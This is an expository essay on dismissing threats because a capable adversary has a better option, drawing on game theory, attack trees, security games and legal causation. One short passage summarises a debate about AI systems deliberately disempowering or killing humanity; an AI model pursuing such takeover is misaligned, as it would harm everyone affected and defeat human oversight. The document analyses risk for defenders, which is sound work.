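# Dismissing a threat because a capable adversary would have better options

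## The argument and the terms it uses

People who assess large dangers often set one aside on the ground that anyone able to cause it would have an easier or more effective way to do harm. In the same way, a householder can ignore the risk of lock-picking while a window beside the door stays open, because a burglar who can pick the lock can also climb through the window, and climbing is quicker. We can call this reasoning the dominance argument, after a term in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

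*Weakest Link Security* (2005), on the blog Schneier on Security, repeats a story about an organisation that put expensive security technology on every door. Nobody had checked that the doors locked by default, so anyone who turned a handle could walk in. O'Reilly's *Rule of the Weakest Link* gives a similar example from computing, in which a hacker will not spend weeks guessing at an encrypted password file if the password is written down on an assistant's desk.

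Both titles allude to the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on a Dutch university's computer science site, objects that engineers build secure systems with spare strength, not as chains, just as they build aircraft that can lose an engine and keep flying. The objection is sound for defences that stand one behind the other. If a burglar must get through the door and then open a safe, a stronger safe helps even when the door is flimsy. But the dominance argument applies only to alternatives that are each enough alone, such as getting in through a door or a window.

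The argument has the following general form. An agent could cause some harm by route A. Any agent who can take route A can also take route B, which serves the agent's purpose at least as well. The agent will therefore take B, so the defender can ignore A. The argument assumes that the agent chooses deliberately and that B remains available.

### Software, weapons and AI

In software security, the better option is often a power the attacker already has. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could switch off Windows security features by editing certain settings. Only administrators can edit those settings, which exist so that administrators can decide security policy. Chen compares the complaint to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

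A version of this argument appears in weapons policy. The intelligence official Robert Walpole told the U.S. Senate in 2002 that an attack on American territory with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials was more likely to come by other means than by missile. Those other means are cheaper, easier to acquire, more reliable and more accurate, and they let the attacker stay anonymous.

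Machine learning researchers have made this argument about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. In a favourite scenario, someone alters a stop sign very slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) replied that knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

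The argument also appears in the debate about whether AI could destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes systems that build nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and overpower everyone all at once. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks this very unlikely. He expects that by the time any AI can do it, other AI systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. His version differs from the burglar example because the burglar himself chooses the window over the lock, while Christiano expects other, earlier systems to act before any AI can build the nanotechnology.

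### Definitions

A threat model states who might attack or fail, what they can do, what they want, and which attacks the defender will and will not try to stop. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model by the attacker's capabilities and says it should identify the threats of concern and "rule some threats explicitly out of scope". The guide's model for the internet assumes that nobody has broken into the computers at either end of a connection, but that the attacker controls almost everything in between and can read, remove, alter or forge any message.

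The dominance argument is only one reason designers leave attacks out of a threat model. Rescorla, in *SSL and TLS* (2001), a book on encrypted connections, remarks that protocol designers do not usually worry about denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unusable. They grant that these attacks matter but leave them out because preventing them is extraordinarily difficult, a reason that concerns the defender's abilities rather than the attacker's preferences.

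NIST's *adversary*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, defines an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. A note from the US Department of Homeland Security, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Adversary*, adds that an adversary may lack the capability to act on that intent. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, extends the word to dangers with no person behind them. This broader use is helpful for making lists, but the dominance argument needs an agent, meaning a person, an organisation or an AI system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs also blow over in the wind, but the argument does not apply there because the wind does not choose easier routes over harder ones.

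A failure mode is a particular way harm could happen, such as a car driving through a junction because its software missed the sign. One failure mode can have deliberate and accidental causes at once.

Capability is what an agent is able to do, given its skill, knowledge, money and access. An agent can be capable in one respect and not in another. Rescorla and Korver note that one attacker may be able to send forged messages but not read the replies, while another can read traffic but not write any. Capability is also separate from willingness. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, writes that organised criminals will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students probing a system usually stop short of bribery and blackmail, even if they are capable of both.

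In this argument, the better option is another way for the agent to reach its goal. It has to be better by the agent's own standards, and the agent has to be able to take it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an intruder at a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both to a pair of glasses that fools only the face-recognition software. This holds if the intruder can get the prosthetic.

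An option is dominated when another available option is at least as good in every respect that matters to the agent, and better in at least one. Suppose these invented numbers stand for how well each option turns out for the burglar, after allowing for effort and risk:

| The burglar's option | Street empty | Neighbour watching |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the lock | 4 | 1 |
| Climb through the window | 6 | 3 |

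The window has a higher payoff than the lock in both columns, so it strictly dominates. If the 3 were a 1, the two options would tie when a neighbour is watching, and the window would dominate only weakly. If the 3 were a 0, neither would dominate. This could happen because a neighbour might mistake a man bent over a lock for a resident, but call the police on a man climbing through a window. In that case, if *p* is the probability that a neighbour is watching, the burglar's expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) + *p* from the lock and 6(1 − *p*) from the window, so the lock is better when *p* exceeds two thirds.

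An observer can predict less from weak dominance than from strict dominance. *MA3662 Lecture 3*, course notes on game theory from City, University of London, states that a rational player should never use a strictly dominated strategy. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe a game in which two players each receive 1 if both pick their second option, and nothing otherwise. The first option is weakly dominated, but a player who expects the other to pick the first option gains nothing by switching to the second, so both may keep picking the first.

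The columns of such a table can also be the criteria by which an agent compares its options, and the result then depends on which criteria are included. Walpole ranked the missile last on cost, reliability, accuracy and anonymity. In the same testimony, he told the U.S. Senate that missiles provide prestige, coercive diplomacy and deterrence, which other means of delivery do not. A missile may therefore be a dominated option for a terrorist group that only wants to strike, but still be very valuable to a government that wants its neighbours to fear it.

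### Impossible, improbable, harmless

An attack can work perfectly well and still be dominated, but calling a failure mode dominated is easily mistaken for calling it impossible. Microsoft (2013) thanked someone for reporting that a file with a certain name in a certain directory could disable a machine until its owner restarted it. The company promised to fix the fault but declined to call it a security vulnerability, because only administrators can write to that directory. A working demonstration refutes the claim that an attack is impossible, but someone who said that the attacker had a better option would have to reconsider only on learning that the option was gone.

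Improbability is closer to the dominance argument, since people often use that argument to conclude that a threat is improbable. But a failure can also be improbable because few people want it or because it requires a run of bad luck, and neither reason involves a better option. Ranking two routes also doesn't establish how probable either one is. Walpole ranked missiles below other means of attacking American territory. He also told the U.S. Senate that the probability of a missile with a weapon of mass destruction being used against American forces or interests was higher than during most of the Cold War, and growing.

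A dominated failure can also be large. Christiano agrees that an AI able to overpower humanity with nanotechnology would be a catastrophe if its makers had failed to align it (to give it the aims they intended), but he disputes the order in which events would happen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, tests for these things separately. An ability goes on the list for closest tracking only if it meets five criteria. Among them, the ability must have a traceable causal path to severe harm, and the harm must reach the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not already cause it at that scale and cost with existing tools. This last criterion resembles the dominance argument but adds a useful precaution. A state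 laboratory may already be able to make a given pathogen when a novice cannot, so the company has to ask about the novice separately. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. The 2025 text reserves that grade for abilities that create a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

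### What people conclude from it

People draw four conclusions from the argument, sometimes without noticing which:

1. The failure will not happen.
2. Defending against it is wasted effort.
3. Studying it is wasted effort.
4. The overall risk is low.

These conclusions need different support, and someone can accept one while rejecting another. Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do*, about an attack open only to administrators, draws the second conclusion without reservation. It calls defending against a compromised administrator "pointless" and says that routing the attack through the faulty program only adds "style points". Walpole ranked the missile lower but told the U.S. Senate that the intelligence agencies "must work both threats". Gilmer and colleagues doubt that barely visible changes to images matter much for security but see many reasons within machine learning to keep studying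 them. Christiano begins his list of agreements with Yudkowsky by saying that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

### Why defenders rely on it

Defenders have limited money and attention, but the list of things that could go wrong is endless. Rescorla imagines papers kept in an unbreakable safe, in an office where someone has hidden a video camera. The camera records the papers when the owner takes them out to read. He writes that designers who won't say which attacks they will ignore typically end up deadlocked, trying to counter every possible threat. Costs generally rise with each additional attack they prevent, so he would have them stop when a measure costs more than the risk it removes.

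Schneier illustrates the argument with PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys. A spy had far easier ways to read their messages than breaking the key, such as using a program that records what the victim types. Schneier compares the longer key to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good. He advises analysts to ask colleagues to add to their list of attacks, which may take months, and warns that they may still have forgotten one.

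Sorting reports also takes work. Chen receives so many of the administrator kind that he wrote this one up before realising he had already published a post on the same complaint. W3C recommends that designers document the threats they decide to accept, so that people who build on the design know the designers saw those threats and left them unsolved. Later engineers can also check this record when circumstances change. Rescorla warns that if an attack everyone thought impractical turns out to be simple, systems stay exposed until their makers revise the threat model and then the software.

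## The premises, and what follows from them

The dominance argument uses four premises to get from what an agent can do to what it will do. To state them exactly, we sort agents into types, where agents of the same type have the same abilities and aims. Let *t* be a type, and F(*t*) the options open to it, which always include doing nothing. Let *f* be the failure that the defender hopes to ignore, and *g* the better option. Let *u*(*t*, *x*) be the payoff that an agent of type *t* expects from option *x*, by its own standards. The symbol ∈ means "is one of".

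| Premise | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whoever can cause the failure can also take the better option | If *f* ∈ F(*t*), then *g* ∈ F(*t*) |
| Preference | The agent rates the better option at least as high | *u*(*t*, *g*) ≥ *u*(*t*, *f*) |
| Choice | The failure comes only from deliberate agents who take their best option | *f* happens only if an agent picks it, and agents pick an *x* in F(*t*) with the highest *u*(*t*, *x*) |
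| Persistence | The better option stays open | *g* is still in F(*t*) when the agent acts |

Reach and Preference have to hold for every type of agent that can cause the failure. An agent that gains skill or money changes type, so both premises have to hold for future burglars as well as current ones. Persistence covers the case where the burglar stays the same but someone bricks up the window.

To see that the premises rule the failure out, suppose that an agent of type *t* does bring about *f*:

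1. By Choice, the agent picked *f* deliberately, and nothing else open to it had a higher payoff.
2. Since the agent could take *f*, it could also take *g*, by Reach.
3. By Persistence, *g* was still open when the agent acted.
4. By Preference, *g* was worth at least as much to the agent as *f*. If *g* was worth more, this contradicts step 1, so the agent cannot have picked *f*.

Step 4 doesn't rule out *f* when *f* and *g* are worth exactly the same to the agent, because picking *f* then violates none of the premises. The defender must either show that *g* is strictly better or assume that an indifferent agent won't pick *f*.

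### Ties and dominated strategies

This gap matters because ties are common. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, call them "a fundamentally recurring situation". In a security game, a defender spreads guards over a set of targets, and an attacker who knows the pattern picks one target. A defender who avoids giving any target too much or too little protection tends to leave several equally attractive to the attacker. Most work in the field assumes that an indifferent attacker will pick the target that suits the defender best, because the defender can usually break the tie by moving a small amount of protection from one target to another.

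Guo and colleagues show that this can fail when guards have to follow fixed schedules. In their example, one patrol covers four targets. Under the usual assumption about ties, the defender's best pattern gives an expected payoff of −1/3, but no small adjustment to that pattern secures more than about −2/3. A different pattern would have secured almost −1/2. A defender who relies on the assumption is therefore overconfident and chooses the wrong pattern.

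Osborne (2017) shows in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, that a strictly dominated action is not a best response to any belief about what others will do. A defender who can show that an attack is strictly dominated therefore doesn't need to know what the attacker believes about guards, alarms or neighbours.

Weak dominance supports dismissing a threat almost as strongly as strict dominance does, because a weakly dominated attack is reasonable only for an attacker who is certain that the alternative would be no better. If a burglar's best way in is the window, except when a neighbour is watching and the lock is equally good, then a burglar who is certain of being watched may choose either. A burglar with any doubt about being watched does better to choose the window.

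Preference is a weaker condition than either kind of dominance, because it compares only expected payoffs. It can hold even when *f* would be better in some circumstances. But to tell whether it holds, the defender has to know how probable the agent thinks those circumstances are.

### Where each premise is weakest

Reach fails in the intermediate range, where an agent can cause the failure but cannot yet take the better option. Suppose someone dismissed smaller attacks because a terrorist group could do more damage with smallpox. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, a study of how to divide a defence budget, observes that potential attackers may have no access to smallpox stocks. A group without them could still carry out the smaller attacks. Even a failed attempt can do damage. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, give the example of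 a robber who wrecks a cash machine with explosives but fails to get the money. They therefore count the damage from attacks that never reach the attacker's main goal, which earlier methods for weighing one measure of an attack against another left out.

Defenders seldom know what attackers want, so it is hard to verify which option an attacker would prefer. Bier notes that a terrorist group with smallpox might decline to use it for fear of an epidemic in its own community. Other attackers may value publicity above damage and choose the Statue of Liberty over a target whose destruction would kill more people and do more economic harm. Bier also mentions computer hackers who enjoy the challenge of attacking the most secure systems, so an easier route would not attract them.

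Attitudes to risk can also reverse a ranking. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe cite research showing that some attackers, including terrorist groups, are risk-averse. Such a group might prefer an attack that is certain to achieve 40 units of whatever it wants over one with an even chance of achieving 100 or nothing, even though the second attack achieves 50 on average. An analyst who looked only at averages would rank the second attack higher and dismiss the one the group would carry out.

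Watching what attackers do may not reveal their preferences either. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower of unknown type responds with its best option. They call it "rather unreasonable in practice" to assume that a defender knows which targets every kind of attacker prefers. They prove that a leader who sees only the followers' actions can do extremely badly. In games they constructed to be hard, with payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the leader's accumulated loss is on the order of 2⁶⁴, although no round is worth more than 1.

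Choice excludes accidents, which involve no ranking of options. It also excludes agents who rank their options badly. People do this even when the stakes are high and the right choice is simple. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance at a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the outcome, at an average cost of $6,600. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* reports on another admissions system, whose applicants were well educated and had been told that ranking programmes truthfully was their best strategy. Of the 704 lists in which an obvious misstatement of preferences could show up, 137 contained one.

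Shorrer and Sóvágó's results suggest that college applicants make dominated choices more often when they lose less by them on average. A professional criminal may choose with more care than a college applicant, but if attackers err in the same way, Choice is least reliable where the better option is only slightly better. For terrorism, Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, regard the assumption that attackers are rational or strategic as a limitation of existing models.

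The premise that the better option will persist is vulnerable because that option is usually dangerous too, so somebody has good reason to close it. A householder who leaves a weak lock on the door because the window is open has to remember to reconsider the lock once the window has a latch.

### The value of blocking

The proof gives a yes-or-no answer, but a defender with a budget needs to know how much harm a measure would prevent. Let *h*(*x*) be the harm that option *x* does to the defender, and let *n*(*t*) be the number of agents of type *t*. Write *b*(*t*) for the best option of type *t*, by its own ranking, and *b*′(*t*) for its best option once *f* is gone. The value of blocking *f* is then

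V(*f*) = Σ *n*(*t*) × [*h*(*b*(*t*)) − *h*(*b*′(*t*))]

where Σ means adding up over all types. If the defender faces one agent of unknown type, *n*(*t*) becomes the probability of each type. Bollini and colleagues calculate a leader's expected payoff on the same plan, finding each type's best response and weighting the result by how common the type is.

When all four premises hold and no indifferent agent picks *f*, the value of blocking is zero. Every agent chooses an option other than *f*, so blocking *f* changes nobody's choice. The two harms inside the brackets are then equal for each type, however large *h*(*f*) is.

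If some agents do prefer *f*, the value of blocking it depends on what they do next. If *f* does 50 units of harm, blocking it prevents all 50 when the agent gives up, makes no difference when the agent switches to another route that also does 50, and adds 30 when the new route does 80.

Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but is so expensive that only those of more than 100 storeys have it. If the attackers move to 99-storey buildings, the owner of a protected tower gains a great deal, but the total risk to society falls by only a small percentage. The value of blocking therefore depends on whose harm *h* measures. Bier finds that separate owners, each counting only their own losses, generally spend more on defence than a single authority responsible for all of them would. Part of the extra spending just moves attacks from one owner to another.

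Defending one target can increase the defender's expected loss, as shown by a model that Bier developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. The attacker multiplies the value it places on a successful attack on each of two targets by the chance of success, then attacks the target with the higher product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first target is worth 10 to both attacker and defender, and an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.6. The second is worth 8 to the attacker and 100 to the defender, and an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.5. The attacker compares 6 with 4 and chooses the first target, so the defender expects to lose 6. If the defender halves the chance of success at the first target, its product falls to 3. The attacker then switches to the second target, and the defender's expected loss rises to 50.

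Bier concludes that a target can be "too secure". If a defender cannot improve the weaker site, throwing resources away may be better than strengthening the safer one further. The model assumes that attackers observe defences perfectly, which is more realistic for concrete barriers than for undercover guards. It also initially assumes that the attacker will strike somewhere. When Bier adds a cost of attacking, stronger defences still divert some attackers to other targets, but they deter others from attacking at all.

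### The agent's ranking and the defender's

The formula uses two different rankings of the options. The agent chooses according to its payoffs *u*, while *h* measures the resulting harm to the defender. Analysts can easily confuse the two when they call an option "worse" without saying for whom.

Bier criticises an earlier model in which the attacker and defender agree exactly on the value of each target. Under that assumption, blocking a route can never backfire, because the attacker already takes the most harmful option available and its next choice can be at most as harmful. If the attacker only slightly prefers one route to another, the defender gains only slightly from closing the preferred one. Neither result holds once the attacker and defender rank the targets differently.

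Suppose an agent rates *f* at 10 and a substitute at 9, but *f* does 500 units of harm and the substitute does 20. If the defender blocks *f*, the agent will switch to the substitute and lose only a tenth of its payoff, but the harm will fall by 480 units. Blocking *f* can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent has a substitute it likes almost as much.

If the agent's ratings are reversed, so that the substitute is worth 10 and *f* is worth 9, and the other premises hold, then blocking *f* has no value. But if the defender thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent still prefers *f*, the expected value of blocking is 5% of 480, or 24 units per agent, which is more than the whole harm from the substitute. A defender therefore needs much stronger evidence about an agent's preferences to ignore a catastrophe than to ignore a nuisance.

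Designers of security analysis tools have been slow to separate the attacker's side from the defender's. Attack-defence trees are diagrams of the ways to attack a system and the measures that would stop each one. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) reports that earlier work measured attributes such as cost and time only from the attacker's point of view. The paper gives each side its own measures, so an analyst can see how difficult the defender could make an attack with any given budget.

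### Two routes that excuse each other

Suppose 10 attackers can each use route A or route B, which they find equally good. Each attacker does 50 units of harm by either route. If both routes are closed, the attackers give up.

| Routes closed | Total harm | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 |
| A only | 500 | 0 |
| B only | 500 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 500 |

Blocking A or B alone has no value, because the attackers would all use the other. The people responsible for A and B can each truthfully say that the attackers have an equally good alternative. If each measure costs 100, each looks like a waste of money, although spending 200 on both would prevent 500 units of harm.

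The error is to add up values that belong to different situations. Blocking A is worth nothing while B stays open, and 500 once B is closed. The proof also can't justify dismissing both routes at once. A defender who dismisses A when the options tie has to assume that indifferent attackers use B, and dismissing B requires the opposite assumption. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) describes the same inconsistency between two defenders who each protect one target. Each assumes that the attacker will break a tie by striking the other's target, but the attacker is certain to strike one of the two.

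American courts have dealt with a similar excuse in negligence cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.* (1927), two separate fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court stated the rule that each of two wrongdoers in such a case is responsible for the entire damage. Open Casebook's *Causation*, a chapter for law students, says the law tends not to let each party "point the finger at the other". The courts were assigning blame for a past loss, while a security planner is deciding how to spend money, but both have to consider the causes together because each looks irrelevant when examined alone.

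Ranking threats in a list encourages this mistake because each item is scored separately. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) object to the military practice of ranking assets by priority and protecting them from the top down. The best pair to protect may not include the best single choice. A town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck will station it in the centre, but with two trucks it would put both elsewhere. Similarly, a defender who can close only one route in the table should close neither, while one who can close two should close both.

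When an attacker has many equally good routes, closing them all may cost too much. Bier shows that as the number of identical targets grows, a single defender eventually does best to protect none of them, because the chance that the attacker will choose any particular one becomes too small to justify the expense. Making any attack less attractive, through the threat of retaliation or the loss of foreign aid, may then be more effective because it applies to every route at once.

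### One better option for everyone, or a different one for each

Under the premises, a single *g* is better than *f* for every type ("there is a *g* such that, for every *t*, …"). People often establish only the weaker claim that each type has some better option, which may differ from type to type ("for every *t*, there is a *g* such that …"). The strong claim implies the weak one, but not the other way round.

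Osborne's slides contain a table of payoffs that shows the difference. We can read it as the choice of a burglar who doesn't know which side of the house a neighbour is watching:

| The burglar's option | Neighbour at the front | Neighbour at the back |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the side-door lock | 1 | 1 |
| Climb in at the back | 4 | 0 |
| Climb in at the front | 0 | 4 |

Let *q* be the probability that a burglar assigns to the neighbour being at the front. The lock is worth 1, the back window 4*q* and the front window 4(1 − *q*). The back window beats the lock when *q* is above 1/4, and the front window beats it when *q* is below 3/4. Every burglar therefore has a better option than picking the lock, but neither window beats the lock for every burglar, because each is worth nothing if the neighbour is on that side of the house.

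The weak claim is enough for the proof, because each type has its own better option and steps 1 to 4 hold for each type in turn. But the defender has more to check, because persistence has to hold for several options. If any one of them is lost, the failure can return for some agents while the rest behave as predicted. Suppose the householder bars only the back window. A burglar who is 90% sure that the neighbour is at the front now expects 0.4 from the front window and 1 from the lock, so he picks the lock. A burglar who is 90% sure that the neighbour is at the back acts as before.

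A burglar who tosses a coin between the two windows expects a payoff of 2 in either column, which beats the lock in both. Osborne states the general result that an action is never the best response to any belief exactly when some such random mixture strictly dominates it. The coin toss is therefore better than the lock for all burglars who differ only in what they believe about the neighbour. This doesn't extend to burglars who differ in ability, because one who cannot climb gains nothing from a coin toss between windows.

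A defender can sometimes prove the strong claim without listing attacker types. In the Microsoft cases, nobody could use the reported fault without already being an administrator, so anyone able to attack already had the better option. A defender who relies on the weak claim has no such proof, and a single overlooked type can make the conclusion wrong. The learning method of Bollini and colleagues at first skips rare types because studying them would take too many rounds. Their leader loses little by this because payoffs in their model lie between 0 and 1. For a real defender, a skipped type that makes up one attacker in a thousand might do ten thousand times the usual harm.

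### Testing the four conclusions

The premises support some of the conclusions people draw from the argument much better than others. They do imply that the failure will not happen, but in large part because Choice already assumes that the failure has no accidental causes.

The premises also imply that defending against *f* is wasted effort, since blocking it has no value. This holds only while the defender's other plans stay fixed. A defender who intends to close *g* next year has to work out the value of closing both.

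Studying *f* may still be worthwhile, because someone has to find out which agents can cause the failure, what else they can do and what they want before anyone can assert the premises. Bier cites a suggestion that intelligence about attackers may in some situations be more cost-effective than defence against particular attacks. Bollini and colleagues provide some mathematical support for this. The leader in their model can do very badly when it sees only what followers do, but it can learn to play well if it also finds out each follower's type afterwards. Its total shortfall then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

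The premises do not support the claim that overall risk is low. Total harm is the sum of *n*(*t*) × *h*(*b*(*t*)) over all types. When the premises hold and no indifferent agent picks *f*, no one chooses *f*, so it drops out of the sum. The premises put no upper limit on the harm from the options that agents do choose. If the agents want to do as much harm as possible, the premises set a lower limit. Such an agent rates *g* at least as high as *f* because *g* is at least as harmful, so every agent able to cause *f* will do at least that much harm in some other way. For example, someone who dismisses an attack because terrorists have a more destructive option is assuming that this option is available to them.

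The argument is more useful for redirecting effort. Suppose 10 attackers want to do as much harm as they can and have only two routes, *g*, which does 70 units of harm per attack, and *f*, which does 60. They all choose *g* and do 700 units of harm, so the defender is right to start there. But if the defender closes only *g*, all 10 switch to *f* and do 600 units, so closing *g* prevents only 100. To prevent the other 600, the defender also has to close *f*, the route that the argument was used to dismiss.

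## Working out which attacks are dominated

Dismissing an attack as dominated requires first listing the attacker's options and comparing them. Security engineers often do this with an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative routes and required steps, each with a cost. Schneier explained the method in 1999 with the example of a safe.

### The safe and the encrypted e-mail

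The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top of the tree. Four ways to achieve it go below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it will open easily later. Some of these divide further. The attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, perhaps through bribery, threats or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping requires both overhearing a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination in it.

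The analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and then works upwards, taking the lowest cost where the attacker has a choice and adding the costs where the attacker needs several steps. The figure at the top is the cost of the cheapest way to open the safe.

The cheapest route can differ between attackers, so the analyst leaves out the branches that a particular attacker cannot or will not use. Which branches those are depends on the attacker's skill, access, money and tolerance of risk. Terrorists who are willing to die can use branches that other attackers would refuse. Schneier suggests ignoring any attack that costs more than $100,000 if the safe holds only that much. Filtering the tree this way lets the analyst check Reach for one type of attacker at a time.

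In his invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000. The attacker would then switch to threats, which cost $60,000, presumably to hire thugs. The pay rise makes bribery $60,000 more expensive but adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe without special equipment, and a bigger rise would add nothing more.

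Schneier's advice about PGP's keys rests on the same rule. Breaking the encryption is only one branch of the tree for reading someone's encrypted e-mail, and making a hard branch harder doesn't make the overall attack any harder. The easier branches include filming the screen with a hidden camera, planting a program that copies the private key once its owner has unlocked it, and guessing the passphrase, which is much easier than guessing the keys PGP generates. The tree also helps an analyst list the assumptions behind PGP's security, such as that nobody could bribe its programmers.

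### Cost and damage together

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga test for dominance on cost and damage together, because cost alone cannot rank attacks that do different amounts of damage. They count lower cost and higher damage as better for the attacker. The Pareto front is the set of attacks that no other attack dominates.

They illustrate this with a factory whose production an attacker wants to stop. The attacker can do so through a cyberattack, which costs 1, or by destroying the production robot. To destroy the robot, the attacker has to force the door, which costs 2, and place a bomb, which costs 3. In thousands of dollars, a forced door does 10 of damage, a destroyed robot 100 and a halt in production 200. The three steps give eight possible attacks:

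| Attack | Cost | Damage | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 200 | – |
| Force the door | 2 | 10 | Cyberattack |
| Place the bomb | 3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Cyberattack and door | 3 | 210 | – |
| Cyberattack and bomb | 4 | 200 | Cyberattack |
| Door and bomb | 5 | 310 | – |
| All three | 6 | 310 | Door and bomb |

The bomb does no damage alone because the attacker hasn't got it inside. The four attacks with a dash in the last column form the Pareto front. Each is the most damaging attack available to someone whose budget exactly covers it. An attacker with a budget of 2 can do no better than the cyberattack, which leaves 1 unspent. The front shows the most damage an attacker could do at each budget, but it predicts what attackers will do only if they want to cause as much damage as possible.

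Forcing the door is a dominated attack, but it is also a step in two attacks on the front. The next table shows the most damage an attacker can do when the defender blocks either the cyberattack or the door:

| Attacker's budget | Nothing blocked | Cyberattack blocked | Door blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 or 4 | 210 | 10 | 200 |
| 5 or more | 310 | 310 | 200 |

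The dominance argument applies to complete attacks, and a step that is useless alone can be essential to one of them. Against attackers with small budgets, blocking the cyberattack prevents nearly all the damage and blocking the door prevents almost none. But against an attacker with a budget of 5, blocking the cyberattack prevents no damage, while blocking the door prevents $110,000 of it. A defender who ignored the door because a cyberattack is cheaper and more harmful would fail to prevent that damage.

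Once the defender blocks the cyberattack, forcing the door is no longer dominated, because no remaining attack does as much damage for a cost of 2 or less. The same is true for an attacker who owns a crowbar but knows nothing about computers. Describing attackers only by a budget misses this case, because it assumes they can buy any ability.

### Discarding options too early

Working up a large tree and keeping only the undominated options at each point can discard steps that a damaging attack needs. At the bottom of the factory tree, placing the bomb costs 3 and doing nothing costs 0, and neither does any damage at that point. An analyst who therefore discarded the bomb would miss the attack that does 310 damage.

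Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve this by adding a third value at each point that records whether the attack achieves the goal there. Placing the bomb achieves its own small goal and doing nothing does not, so the analyst keeps both. One level up, where the goal is to destroy the robot, placing the bomb without forcing the door fails, and the analyst can safely discard it. Forcing the door and placing the bomb together do only 110 of damage at this level, and the other 200 comes at the top, when production stops.

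Choosing too early also causes errors when the attacker wants profit. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, calculate an attacker's expected profit by picking the most profitable alternative at each choice. They warn that this may miss the best attack overall. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, compared this method with a search through complete plans on 500 randomly generated trees. The two methods found the same plan in only 17.4% of the trees.

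One reason is that an attacker may do better by trying two alternatives at once. In an example from Jürgenson and Willemson, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 1,100 including expected penalties, and success is worth 10,000. Under the quick method, the attacker tries only one of A and B, for an expected profit of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Trying both raises the chance of success to 0.768 and the expected profit to 7,680 − 3,300 = 4,380.

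The quick method can also give different answers for the same attack drawn two ways. "A, or both B and C" is logically the same as "A or B, and also A or C", but Jürgenson and Willemson show that one drawing gives a profit of 8,000 and the other 6,100. They prove that the quick method never overstates the attacker's best profit, so any error makes the defender overconfident.

A correct method has to keep more options, which takes more computation. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any attack within a given budget does at least a given amount of damage. A proposed attack is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every attack tree. The problem resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that a weight limit allows.

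The front can also be very large. Suppose an attacker can take any combination of steps that cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each step does damage equal to its cost. Spending more always does more damage, so no combination dominates another. Twenty such steps give more than a million undominated attacks.

Real trees can be much easier to analyse. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga studied a tree of attacks on a sensor network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve. Its 22 steps allow about four million combinations. Checking all of them took 34 hours, while the method with the third value took less than a tenth of a second.

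### More measures, fewer dominated attacks

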